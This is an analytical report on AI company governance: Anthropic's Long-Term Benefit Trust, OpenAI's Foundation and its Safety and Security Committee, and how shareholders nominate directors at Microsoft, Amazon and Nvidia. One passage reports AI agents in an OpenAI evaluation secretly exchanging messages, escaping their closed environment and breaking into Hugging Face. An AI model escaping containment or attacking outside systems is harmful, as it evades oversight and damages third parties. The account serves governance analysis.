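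When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, employees who held valuable shares joined the campaign that brought him back, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Anthropic's employees might be more sympathetic to the trustees. Mowshowitz explains that Class E votes are almost entirely in proportion to the shares that employees have pledged to charity, so those who plan to keep their money have little say. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity. But a promise to give away shares doesn't remove the temptation to make them worth more. Each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion at the offering price, counting some options and unvested awards listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

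The trust may not be completely free to choose its four directors. Mowshowitz describes one of the Class T seats as "trickier" than the others, and Anthropic says on the cover of its S-1 only that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove these directors. If somebody else has to approve the person in that seat, the trust can be sure of choosing only three of the seven directors, one short of a majority.

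Anthropic has also planned for what happens if the Class T share disappears or passes to someone who doesn't support the company's mission. The Standard reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. But the trust could no longer remove a director who ignored them, and that power is the main thing the trust adds to the duties of an ordinary public benefit corporation.

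### What the trust could do in a dispute

Even if nobody overrules the trust, it can't give orders to Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. The trustees would have to find out whether their four directors were willing to do it, replace any who were not, and then wait for the board to vote. All four would have to vote for dismissal, because if one sided with the other three directors, the chief executive would keep the job by four votes to three.

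The trustees would follow the same steps to stop the release of a dangerous model. The structure is strongest in this case because the board decides whether to release a model, and the founders' 50.1% counts only in shareholder votes. A merger generally needs approval from both the board and the shareholders, so the trust's directors could stop the founders from selling Anthropic to a careless buyer, and the founders could block a sale that the trust's directors favoured.

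During the weekend of Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI, Anthropic's investors and clients kept asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. TIME reports that he told them it could not. At that time, the trust did not yet elect a majority of the board. Today four trust-elected directors could dismiss Dario Amodei even if every other director objected, if they were prepared to face the consequences.

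The Los Angeles Times says one of the murkier aspects of the structure is what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had lost their devotion to safety and the trustees' board majority tried to act. The founders couldn't vote the four directors out, but they could ask the employees to help them overrule the trust in a vote, and could threaten to leave, taking much of the company's expertise with them. The trustees would have the law on their side for at least as long as it took to organise that vote, but they might end up in charge of a much weaker company.

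The trust therefore has real power, although some sceptics deny it. It elects a majority of the board, new share issues don't dilute it and its rights don't expire. Its weakness is that the people it is most likely to confront can apparently also assemble the votes to overrule it. If they need Classes E and F to do so, the trust should become more secure when the founders leave, because Mowshowitz reports that Class E ends together with Class F. He expects this to happen well after the period in which Anthropic thinks AI will transform the world, which would be too late for the most important decisions.

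### Whom the trust has put on the board

By October 2026, the trust had apparently elected four directors:

- Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the data software company Confluent, joined in 2024 and left on May 22, 2026.
- Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, joined in May 2025.
- Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House, joined on February 13, 2026.
- Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined on April 14, 2026.

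The trust has explained Hastings' appointment more fully than its others. In Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025), the trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, praises his leadership experience, his philanthropy and his commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society. Hastings ran Netflix for more than 25 years and has served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft. He had recently given Bowdoin College $50 million for research on how AI affects work, relationships and education. He said he was joining because he believed in Anthropic's approach to developing AI. It is natural for a new director to say this, but a trust that exists to check the company might also look for people who doubt its approach.

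Liddell's place on the list is an inference that loops made by elimination, because Anthropic didn't say who had appointed him. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the trust, first thought the same but then decided that Anthropic was more likely counting its president, Daniela Amodei, among the trust's directors. If he was right, the trust's majority depended on one of the managers it was supposed to oversee.

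Anthropic announced that majority when Narasimhan joined, about a year and a half before its own deadline. The majority ended five weeks later when Kreps resigned, which left the trust with three of the six directors. He presumably resigned because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. The trust had still not replaced him on October 7, more than four months after he resigned.

The vacancy left the trust's directors with half the board's votes instead of a majority. Under the September 2026 charter, the chief executive can break a tied board vote if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter. If the board had voted that month on releasing a model, with Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan against and the other three directors in favour, Dario Amodei could have broken the tie in favour of release. If the trust had filled the vacant seat with a director who also opposed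 the release, the board would have rejected it by four votes to three.

Anthropic isn't to blame for this under the published rules, because filling the seat was the trust's job. Trustees who want to use a majority have to keep the seat filled, and they would be wise to have a replacement ready before any director leaves. A company copying the structure could give the trust's remaining directors the departed director's vote until a successor arrives, which Delaware's rule on unequal votes appears to allow.

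### Broad judgment or AI safety expertise

The first trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on making AI systems do what people intend, and Jason Matheny, who ran the policy research organisation RAND. Both later left the trust, as did Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, whose backgrounds were in charities. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined in January 2026 but was not on Lichtenberg's October list of trustees.

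Shah was the only one of the original five who remained. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. His colleagues were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who had joined that month. The fifth seat was empty.

Before Stubbs joined, Kingston thought the trust covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but had less to offer on the risk of people losing control of AI systems. He quoted an earlier comment by Zach Stein-Perlman, a longtime sceptic of the trust, who was concerned that the two AI safety experts might not have been replaced by people with similar expertise, while the trust was appointing directors from outside the field. After reading the S-1, Mowshowitz similarly described the trust as a good governance body rather than an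 AI safety one.

Anthropic wanted trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and never promised a panel of AI safety researchers. It justified having a trust by arguing that AI could do great harm to people who have no contract with the company, ranging from national security risks and economic upheaval to threats to humanity as a whole. An economist who ran a central bank through the 2008 financial crisis knows a lot about some of these dangers. Anthropic also expected the trust to stay out of daily business and deal with rare, extreme events.

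The trustees' job partly supports this argument. They choose directors and decide whether to keep them, which takes good judgment of people and the nerve to resist a popular chief executive. A brilliant alignment researcher might lack both. Many such researchers have also worked for Anthropic or its competitors, or hope to, whereas Bernanke probably doesn't need a job from anyone in the industry. Someone without specialist knowledge may also still be concerned about AI risk. Kingston noted that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

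But the argument works better for the trustees than for the directors they choose. Somebody on the board has to recognise when a reassuring safety test was badly designed, and it's hard to find that person among the trust's appointees. In October 2026 the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan at least runs a company that has to show regulators its products are safe before selling them, so he should know that a promising product can fail its trials. He would still have to rely on Anthropic's staff or outside advisers to tell him whether a test for deceptive behaviour in a model was any good.

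The trustees also can't easily judge how well their directors are handling this if no trustee has the relevant expertise. They may see that a director is diligent and asks sensible questions, but not realize that the answers the director received were wrong. Stubbs should help, because he is used to assessing experimental evidence and advises the US government on national security as a member of the JASON group of scientists, but AI safety is a different subject.

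A safety director needs independence, expertise and motivation, and the share class mainly secures independence. Neither the founders nor the investors can dismiss the trust's directors for an unwelcome vote, which is far more protection than most directors have. Expertise and motivation depend on whom the trustees choose. Two places were vacant in October 2026, and the trustees could have answered much of the criticism by making an AI safety specialist the fifth trustee and electing another to Kreps' old seat on the board.

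## A non-profit that elects the board at OpenAI

At OpenAI, a charity chooses the company's directors, a job that Anthropic gives to a trust. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that develops ChatGPT, and appoints all of its directors. Anyone who wants a safety-minded director on the company's board therefore has to persuade the Foundation's board, so it matters a great deal who chooses the Foundation's board.

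The non-profit's directors choose each other. OpenAI incorporated in Delaware in December 2015 as a non-stock corporation, so the charity has no shareholders to elect directors. When a director leaves, the remaining directors decide who, if anyone, comes next. No investor can buy a vote, which protects the board whether or not it cares about safety. An outsider needs an invitation to join, like the one Open Philanthropy received along with its 2017 grant.

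### November 2023

Before 2025, the charity's board controlled the whole organisation directly, including the for-profit subsidiary that OpenAI had created in 2019 to raise money. In early November 2023 it had six members:

- Sam Altman, the chief executive
- Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the chair of the board
- Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist
- Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
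- Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur

Three other directors had left earlier that year, and the board had not replaced them. With six directors instead of nine, four votes were enough for a majority. On November 17, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley voted to dismiss Altman and to remove Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Brockman resigned the same day.

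Investors had no legal way to reverse the vote, but Microsoft, the largest of them, could offer OpenAI's staff jobs. By November 20 it had said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, had by then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Many employees had expected to sell some of their stakes in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and they would probably have lost that chance if the company had collapsed.

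Late on November 21, the directors agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman regained his seat in March 2024.

The directors kept their legal power throughout. No court overturned the dismissal, and Altman could return only because they consented. In exchange, he stayed off the board at first and accepted an outside review of what had happened. But the directors couldn't keep the organisation going without him. If the 700 employees had carried out their threat to leave, the charity would still have controlled the company and its very good models, but with hardly any staff to work on them.

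The episode's bearing on safety is less clear. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the dismissal, concluded that it followed a breakdown of trust and didn't arise from concerns about product safety or security. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Both accounts could be right, because directors can't oversee safety if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them. The four directors also handled the dismissal badly, giving staff almost no explanation and having no permanent successor ready. They might have kept more of the staff's support if they had published evidence and named a replacement whom the researchers respected.

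Shareholders who regret an election can vote differently the next year, but a charity whose board elects its own members has no such remedy. After three of the directors who had dismissed Altman left OpenAI's board, the new board chose all later directors, and nobody outside it could reinstate the old ones.

### What the Foundation kept in 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the charity's control. Under the proposal, a public benefit corporation would run the business, and the charity would pursue projects in areas such as health care and education (Not For Private Gain, *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring*, 2025). Not For Private Gain is a campaign against the restructuring, led by former OpenAI employee Page Hedley and several public-interest lawyers.

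The plan had to satisfy two state attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, legally represents the beneficiaries of the state's charities, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She and California's Rob Bonta pressed OpenAI to leave the charity in charge. OpenAI changed its plan, and on October 28, 2025 it completed a restructuring that neither attorney general objected to.

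The Foundation now has a financial stake and a separate right to appoint directors. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the stake at 26% of the company when the restructuring closed, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

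The Foundation's right to appoint directors comes from its Class N shares. Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors for as long as it holds these shares, and only its own board can decide to give them up. New share issues can therefore reduce the Foundation's stake without affecting its control over appointments. Its stake has probably fallen already, though it still appoints the whole board. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) gives the company's valuation as $852 billion, and Not For Private Gain (2026) valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. If both figures are right, the stake is now below 24%.

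The memorandum also blocks the obvious ways around Class N. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, issue more Class N shares or create any other shares that vote in director elections, apart from some it may issue for acquisitions.

The Foundation's financial stake creates a temptation that the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust don't have. A release that added 10% to the company's value at closing would have made the Foundation $13 billion richer. Not For Private Gain also raised the concern that the warrant would reward speed when the public might be better off with caution.

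The attorneys general changed what OpenAI's directors may consider. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation balance the shareholders' interests against the public's. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, not the shareholders' financial interests. The members of the Foundation's safety committee must do the same. This duty is stricter than anything in Delaware's default rules, but it would be hard to enforce against a director who considered money without saying so.

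### How shareholders can remove a director

The Foundation can replace the company's directors at any time, but Not For Private Gain reports that the company's charter also lets shareholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. The attorneys general's terms are consistent with this, since they give the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them.

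Suppose investors want to remove a director who keeps opposing releases, and every ordinary share carries one vote. If the Foundation votes its 26% against removal, the investors need about nine-tenths of the remaining 74% to reach the required 66.7%. They can't do this without Microsoft, because the shareholders other than Microsoft and the Foundation hold only 47%. But if later share issues cut the Foundation's stake to 10%, about three-quarters of the other shares would be enough.

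The investors still couldn't choose the replacement. The Foundation would, and it could appoint somebody with the same views. But the threat of removal might make some directors more reluctant to vote no, and the Foundation might pick someone milder to avoid another fight.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation can also stop a release without changing the company's board, through its Safety and Security Committee. The committee began in May 2024 with four directors, including Altman, and could only make recommendations (OpenAI, 2024). Altman had left it by September. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and it gained the power to delay launches (Fortune, 2024).

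The 2025 terms keep the committee inside the Foundation. It oversees how the company develops and releases models, and it can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair can't be a director of the company but may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the same information as the directors. Kolter is therefore an observer at the company, as Microsoft once was, but unlike Microsoft he chairs a committee that can halt releases.

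The committee has used its authority. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had delayed others by asking for more information. He also said it had met no resistance. This is better evidence of influence than most safety directors can offer, since they can rarely point to a decision they changed. However, OpenAI hasn't explained when or why the committee intervened, and a company may readily accept a short delay but resist one that would lose it a major customer.

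A harder test came in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A team at OpenAI had noticed in May that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee.

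The agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, so blocking a release would not have prevented this. The committee's remit also covers development, so it could presumably have ordered OpenAI to suspend the tests, but only if it had heard about the warnings in time. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, but the description is still odd because the Foundation can overrule the company on safety.

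The Foundation could solve the staffing problem if it wanted to. The memorandum requires the company to give the Foundation staff, access to models and other reasonable support for free. If the two disagree about how much is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the Foundation's announcement, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining that board as well.

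Christiano is an unusually clear example of a safety director. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of the models' answers. He later worked on testing advanced models for the US government and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He warns that these numbers express his beliefs and don't come from a precise model. He thinks the industry, including OpenAI, isn't on track to make the risk acceptable. He joined the board because he believes OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably, and he wrote that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism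 of the company's safety practices.

No published rule required OpenAI to choose someone like him. The attorneys general set conditions on independence and on overlap between the boards, but neither asked for a director with expertise in AI safety. Two months earlier, the OpenAI Foundation had used the same freedom to appoint two finance executives, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. Vince was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, which is somewhat relevant experience, though financial risk is very different from the risk of deceptive models. Not For Private Gain noted that both men run companies that are OpenAI customers.

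OpenAI had until late October 2026 to have a second Foundation director, besides Kolter, who didn't sit on the company's board. Christiano's appointment seems to satisfy the condition as the Delaware Department of Justice describes it, since the Foundation now has two such directors. It may not satisfy California's version, which calls for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP being the non-profit) to serve only on the Foundation's board. A strict reader might take that to mean someone who was already a director in 2025, in which case Christiano's appointment would not be enough and a director who serves on both boards would have to give up their seat at the company. OpenAI's own statement that a second director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation fits that reading.

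### What a stock market listing would change

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing without deciding on a date. Its president, Greg Brockman, later said the company would be ready in 2027 (Perez, 2026, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*).

The Foundation's right to appoint directors should survive a stock market listing. Investors' voting agreements usually end when a company lists, but California's terms tie this right to the Class N shares and don't mention an expiry date. Public shareholders might be able to help remove a director, but they couldn't elect one unless the Foundation agreed to change the charter. It would first have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice, which would leave the attorney general time to go to court but wouldn't provide a veto.

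Investors might press the Foundation to let other shareholders elect directors. As one of the largest shareholders, the Foundation would benefit if investors would pay more for shares with that right. Its directors would have to weigh a larger endowment against control of the company, and the terms leave that decision to them.

The safety committee's powers look less secure, because its right to approve the company's actions depends on a contract between the company and the Foundation. OpenAI hasn't published the contract, and the two organisations, which have nearly the same directors, could amend it. They would have to warn California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the contract and the Class N rights will remain in force after a stock market listing.

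California's 2025 terms require a majority of OpenAI's directors to be independent, a condition that could become more useful after a stock market listing. Stock exchanges normally require listed companies to have an independent majority too, but they exempt a company in which one holder has more than half the votes for directors. OpenAI would seem to qualify for this exemption, since the Foundation appoints all its directors, but California's terms would still apply.

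### Directors who oversee themselves

Apart from Kolter and Christiano, everyone on the Foundation's board also sits on the company's. If the company's directors neglected safety, most of the people with the power to dismiss them would be judging their own conduct. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* similarly describes the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. Kolter's testimony about the two delays partly counters Weissman's claim, but it concerns a committee whose chair has no seat on the company's board.

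OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and to make sure that the mission and commercial success advance together. This argument has some merit, because directors who approve the company's budget learn early about a planned model, while a separate charity board might hear of it only shortly before launch. But an observer who receives all the board papers, as Kolter does, learns the same things. The argument therefore supports giving the Foundation's directors full information much more than it supports giving them votes on both boards.

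Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on the duties of each role from the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers. Steven Adler, who formerly led a product safety team at OpenAI, argued in CalMatters' *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* that the safety committee needs more independence than the restructuring gave it. The company's board decides which of its own members count as independent.

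Not For Private Gain also warns that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal to the company, the appointment right would mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The campaign cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special powers for the charity to fend off a takeover by Musk. The report doesn't prove that OpenAI kept the arrangement for this reason, because the attorneys general had also demanded that the charity remain in control. But the right could protect a board from investors whether it was more or less cautious than they were.

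It is harder to say who else should choose the Foundation's directors. Anthropic's trustees, like the Foundation's directors, elect their own successors. OpenAI's investors would probably choose people who cared more about profit, and if the government chose, each new administration could want its own people. Letting an outside scientific body nominate one or two directors would have been a modest improvement, but the attorneys general's published conditions don't include anything like this.

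They rely on enforcement by the states. The memorandum binds only OpenAI and California's attorney general, and a member of the public who thought the Foundation was ignoring its mission would have to persuade an attorney general to act. Jennings and Bonta are elected politicians with many other responsibilities. The memorandum also shows that Bonta's office had economic interests in mind. Its opening pages credit OpenAI with more than a billion dollars of benefit to California each year, and its first condition keeps the company's headquarters in the state.

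The attorneys general reply that they intend to use their powers. *Not For Private Gain* quotes Jennings saying her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* points out that both officials agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI keeps its promises. California's attorney general can meet members of the Foundation's board twice a year and the company's senior staff every quarter, hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review major transactions, and take a dispute to court in San Francisco. OpenAI can't end the memorandum without the attorney general's consent.

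These powers would work well against an open violation, such as an attempt to abolish the safety committee, but would be much less useful if the committee approved a model too readily. The attorney general would first have to learn what the committee knew, and then convince a judge that its members had breached their duty rather than just made a difficult decision badly.

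## Nominating a director at a listed company with one vote per share

At Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, each share carries one vote, no founder has a majority, and any shareholder may nominate a candidate whether or not the board approves. All three hold board elections every year. Amazon's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026) lists 11 seats, and Nvidia's shareholders had 10 to fill in 2026, according to the data service Boardroom Alpha. By contrast, nobody can run for OpenAI's board without the Foundation's support, and Anthropic's founders can outvote everyone else for the seats that the trust doesn't fill.

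All three companies matter for AI safety. Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders and also builds its own models. Amazon builds the Nova models, makes training chips and owns a large stake in Anthropic. Nvidia makes most of the chips that other developers train on, so a safety-minded director there might spend more time on who gets the chips than on model releases.

Most shareholders of a listed company vote by proxy, filling in a card that authorises someone at the meeting to cast their votes. An outsider's candidate can get onto a card in two ways. In a contested election, a shareholder pays for a campaign against the board's candidates. Under proxy access, shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough can make the company list their candidate in its own materials.

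### Running against the board's candidates

A shareholder who wants to put an AI safety researcher on a company's board must first comply with the company's advance notice bylaw, which requires shareholders to name their candidates well before the annual meeting and supply information about them. Federal rules normally require notice at least 60 days before the anniversary of the previous year's meeting, and companies often require more. Microsoft met on December 5, 2025, and its *Annual Meeting* page lists the next meeting for December 8, 2026. The federal rule alone sets a notice deadline of October 6, 2026 for that meeting.

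The candidate also fills in a questionnaire, which can be intrusive. One small drug company asked about nominees' finances, criminal records, social media accounts and economic interest in the nomination. The answers go to the directors the candidate is trying to replace, who will look for mistakes. Microsoft (2025) changed its bylaws to require it to point out certain deficiencies in a nomination notice that arrives on time and let the shareholder correct them. At a company without such a rule, a foundation that files just before the deadline may have to wait a year to try again because its notice left out a date.

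In a contested election, the board and the challenger used to send out separate proxy cards. Shareholders voting by proxy generally had to pick one card, so it was difficult to support ten of the board's candidates and one challenger. *Universal Proxy* (2021), a set of rules from the SEC, the US securities regulator, changed this. Its Rule 14a-19 requires both sides to use a universal proxy card, which lists all the candidates, and has applied to shareholder meetings since September 2022. This helps a lone safety candidate because a pension fund can now vote for her and still support most of the board's candidates.

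In return, the challenger must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes and promise in writing to do so. The law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel warns that a false promise brings liability under the SEC's antifraud rule. The SEC had proposed a threshold of 50%, but CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Universal Proxy Cards and the 67 Percent Solution* (2022) explains that the agency raised it to deter free-riders, who might otherwise get their candidates onto the company's card at almost no cost.

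This duty is lighter than it sounds because the challenger has to ask these shareholders for their votes but doesn't have to win them. According to GableGotwals' *SEC Adopts Universal Proxy Cards* (2021), the challenger can send them a notice directing them to a website. Ballard Spahr (2021) noted that activist campaigns already regularly reached more than 67%.

Persuading shareholders is much harder. Amazon reports that since the start of 2025 it has engaged with 66 of its 100 largest unaffiliated shareholders. The foundation would need to reach many of the same people within a few weeks, and most of them would never have heard of its candidate. It would also have to convince the proxy advisers, which sell voting recommendations to large investors. The two best known are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis.

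Amazon uses majority voting only when there are no more candidates than seats. In a contest, the 11 candidates with the most votes win. Suppose the foundation's researcher runs against the board's 11 candidates, and every shareholder uses all 11 votes. If her supporters all leave out the same board candidate, she needs the support of just over half the shares voted. If they divide evenly over whom to leave out, each board candidate loses only an eleventh of her supporters' votes, and she needs more than eleven-twelfths, or about 92%, to overtake any of them. The foundation therefore has to name the director she should replace, which may make the campaign more personal than it would like.

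A contest will also be expensive. In *Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011), Judge Ginsburg quotes US Chamber of Commerce estimates that recent contests had cost $4 million to $14 million at larger companies and $800,000 to $3 million at smaller ones. These figures are more than 15 years old. The company pays for its defence from corporate funds, while the challenger usually pays its own costs and may be reimbursed if it wins.

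Winning secures the seat for only a year. If the board then leaves the safety director off its own list of candidates, the foundation has to pay for a second campaign or give up the seat.

### When a board may keep a candidate off the ballot

A board that fears losing can try to disqualify the challenger under the advance notice bylaw. Delaware's leading case on this began at AIM ImmunoTech, the drug company with the intrusive questionnaire. The company had four directors and a falling share price. Two people involved in earlier attempts to nominate directors had pleaded guilty to securities crimes, and the challengers had concealed one of these people's involvement. The board rejected those attempts, then rewrote its bylaws in March 2023. In August it used the new bylaws to reject a third attempt, led by Ted Kellner, a major shareholder.

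One of the new bylaws required a nominating shareholder to give details of certain agreements, over the previous ten years, about advising on investments in listed companies or nominating people to run them. Another required the names of all other shareholders known to support the nomination. These requirements extended to the shareholder's relatives and associates and to people "acting in concert" with them, so Kellner would have had to ask strangers about agreements he had never heard of. A bylaw on share ownership was a single sentence of 1,099 words. AIM's chairman indicated in his testimony that the directors had not read it line by line because that would have taken too long.

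Delaware's chief justice, Seitz (2024), in *Kellner v. AIM ImmunoTech Inc*, set out a two-step test for such bylaws:

1. The bylaw must be lawful. It has to be consistent with state law and the charter and deal with a proper subject. Courts presume that it is valid, and a challenger has to show that it could not operate lawfully in any circumstances.
2. The board must have acted fairly. If it adopts or uses the bylaw during a contest, it must be responding to a real threat and have a proper motive. Its response must also be proportionate and leave shareholders free to choose.

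The 1,099-word sentence failed the first step because it was unintelligible. The court found the other five disputed bylaws lawful but refused to enforce them, because the directors had adopted them mainly to defeat Kellner and stay in control. But Kellner had given false and misleading answers, and the court closed the case without putting his candidates on a ballot.

A safety foundation could easily run into similar bylaws. It may fund dozens of research groups, share advisers with some of them and sign open letters with others. A hostile board could claim that they were all acting in concert and that the foundation had failed to disclose their dealings with each other. The foundation would have a good chance in court if the board had adopted the bylaw during the campaign, but a worse one if the bylaw had been adopted years earlier with no challenger in sight, because an improper motive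 would be harder to prove. Seitz cites a count of more than 685 companies that amended their advance notice bylaws in response to the universal proxy rules.

Hunton's *Delaware Supreme Court Rules on Closely Watched Challenge to Advance Notice Bylaws* (2024) describes the decision as useful to both companies and activists. A court may no longer strike down a bylaw for the harm it might do in hypothetical cases, which helps companies, and activists can cite the decision against boards that change the rules to stop them. But since a court will review a bylaw's fairness only in a real dispute, a foundation may have to spend heavily on a campaign before it learns whether the bylaw will be upheld.

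The requirement to act fairly also limits a board's power to add seats. Seitz cites an earlier case in which Liquid Audio's directors, during a contest, expanded the board to weaken the challengers' influence. The court undid the expansion, although the directors normally had the power to make it.

Shareholders can try to prevent such trouble. According to PRI's *Fair Director Elections at NVIDIA CORPORATION*, Myra Young and other Nvidia shareholders proposed requiring shareholder approval for stricter advance notice bylaws, such as any that demanded more than 90 days' notice. The Kellner test applies to Amazon and Nvidia because they are Delaware corporations. Microsoft is a Washington corporation, and courts there may follow Delaware's reasoning but don't have to.

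### Proxy access and the price of 3%

Proxy access spares the nominating shareholder most of the cost of a campaign, because the company distributes the candidate's details with those of its own nominees. Under the bylaw that Microsoft (2016) describes, a shareholder or group of up to 20 that has owned at least 3% of the shares continuously for three years may nominate two people or 20% of the board, whichever is greater. Davis Polk reports that the great majority of companies with proxy access have similar terms. Amazon describes its terms only as "market-standard", which presumably means much the same. If so, shareholders could nominate two people to its board of 11, since 20% is 2.2 seats.

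The thresholds are modest as percentages but large in dollars because the companies are so valuable. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) puts the shares held by outside investors at $3.6 trillion at the end of 2025. Boardroom Alpha's *Amazon.com Inc (AMZN) 2026 Annual Meeting* gives Amazon's market value as $2.8 trillion in May 2026. Nvidia's market value reached $5 trillion in October 2025.

| Company | Value used | Cost of 3% | Average cost to each of 20 holders |
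|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $3.6 trillion | $108 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Amazon | $2.8 trillion | $84 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Nvidia | $5 trillion | $150 billion | $7.5 billion |

No charity could pay these sums alone. The Gates Foundation, one of the richest in the world, had an endowment of roughly $77 billion at the end of 2024, which is less than the price of 3% of Amazon. Buying 3% of Microsoft would cost 3,600 times the $30 million that Open Philanthropy once granted to OpenAI. Even if 20 foundations split the purchase, each would need to hold several billion dollars of a single company's shares, and US tax law discourages private foundations from taking such risks with their endowments.

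A foundation that bought its shares in October 2026 would also have to wait until October 2029 to nominate a director. That is a long wait for anyone who believes AI may become extremely dangerous within three years.

Large asset managers can meet the threshold more easily. Boardroom Alpha lists Invesco and JPMorgan Chase as Amazon's ninth and tenth largest shareholders, each with about 1%, worth roughly $27 billion. Three holders of that size could together nominate a safety director if they had held their shares long enough. In 2016 Microsoft made this kind of cooperation a little easier by clarifying when a group of funds counts as one shareholder and by starting to count shares that a holder has lent out but can recall within five business days.

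Yet shareholders have hardly ever used proxy access. The best-known early attempt came in 2016, when the investment firm GAMCO nominated a director at the energy company National Fuel Gas. The company rejected the nomination, arguing that GAMCO wanted to influence control of the business. Proxy access bylaws generally exclude investors with that aim. GAMCO withdrew within weeks.

Shareholders have good reasons not to use the right. An asset manager with 3% of a company can usually get a meeting with its directors, and has little to gain from a public fight over one candidate. Losing can also prevent a quick second attempt. The Race to the Bottom's *No-Action Letter for Microsoft, Corp. Prevents Exclusion of Proxy Access Bylaw Proposal* describes a clause in Microsoft's 2015 bylaw that barred shareholders from renominating a candidate for two years if he or she got less than 25% of the votes.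 The universal proxy card has since removed much of the appeal of proxy access, because it puts a challenger's candidate on the company's card without requiring a 3% stake or a three-year wait, though the challenger must still solicit holders of at least 67% of the voting power.

### Why proxy access is left to each company

Proxy access depends on each company's bylaws because a court struck down a federal rule that would have applied to almost every listed company. The SEC's *Facilitating Shareholder Director Nominations* (2010) introduced Rule 14a-11, which would have let shareholders who had held 3% of a company's shares for three years nominate candidates for up to a quarter of the board. The same 3% and three-year thresholds later became standard in bylaws. Two business groups sued, the SEC suspended the rule before it took effect, and a federal appeals court in Washington struck it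 down in July 2011.

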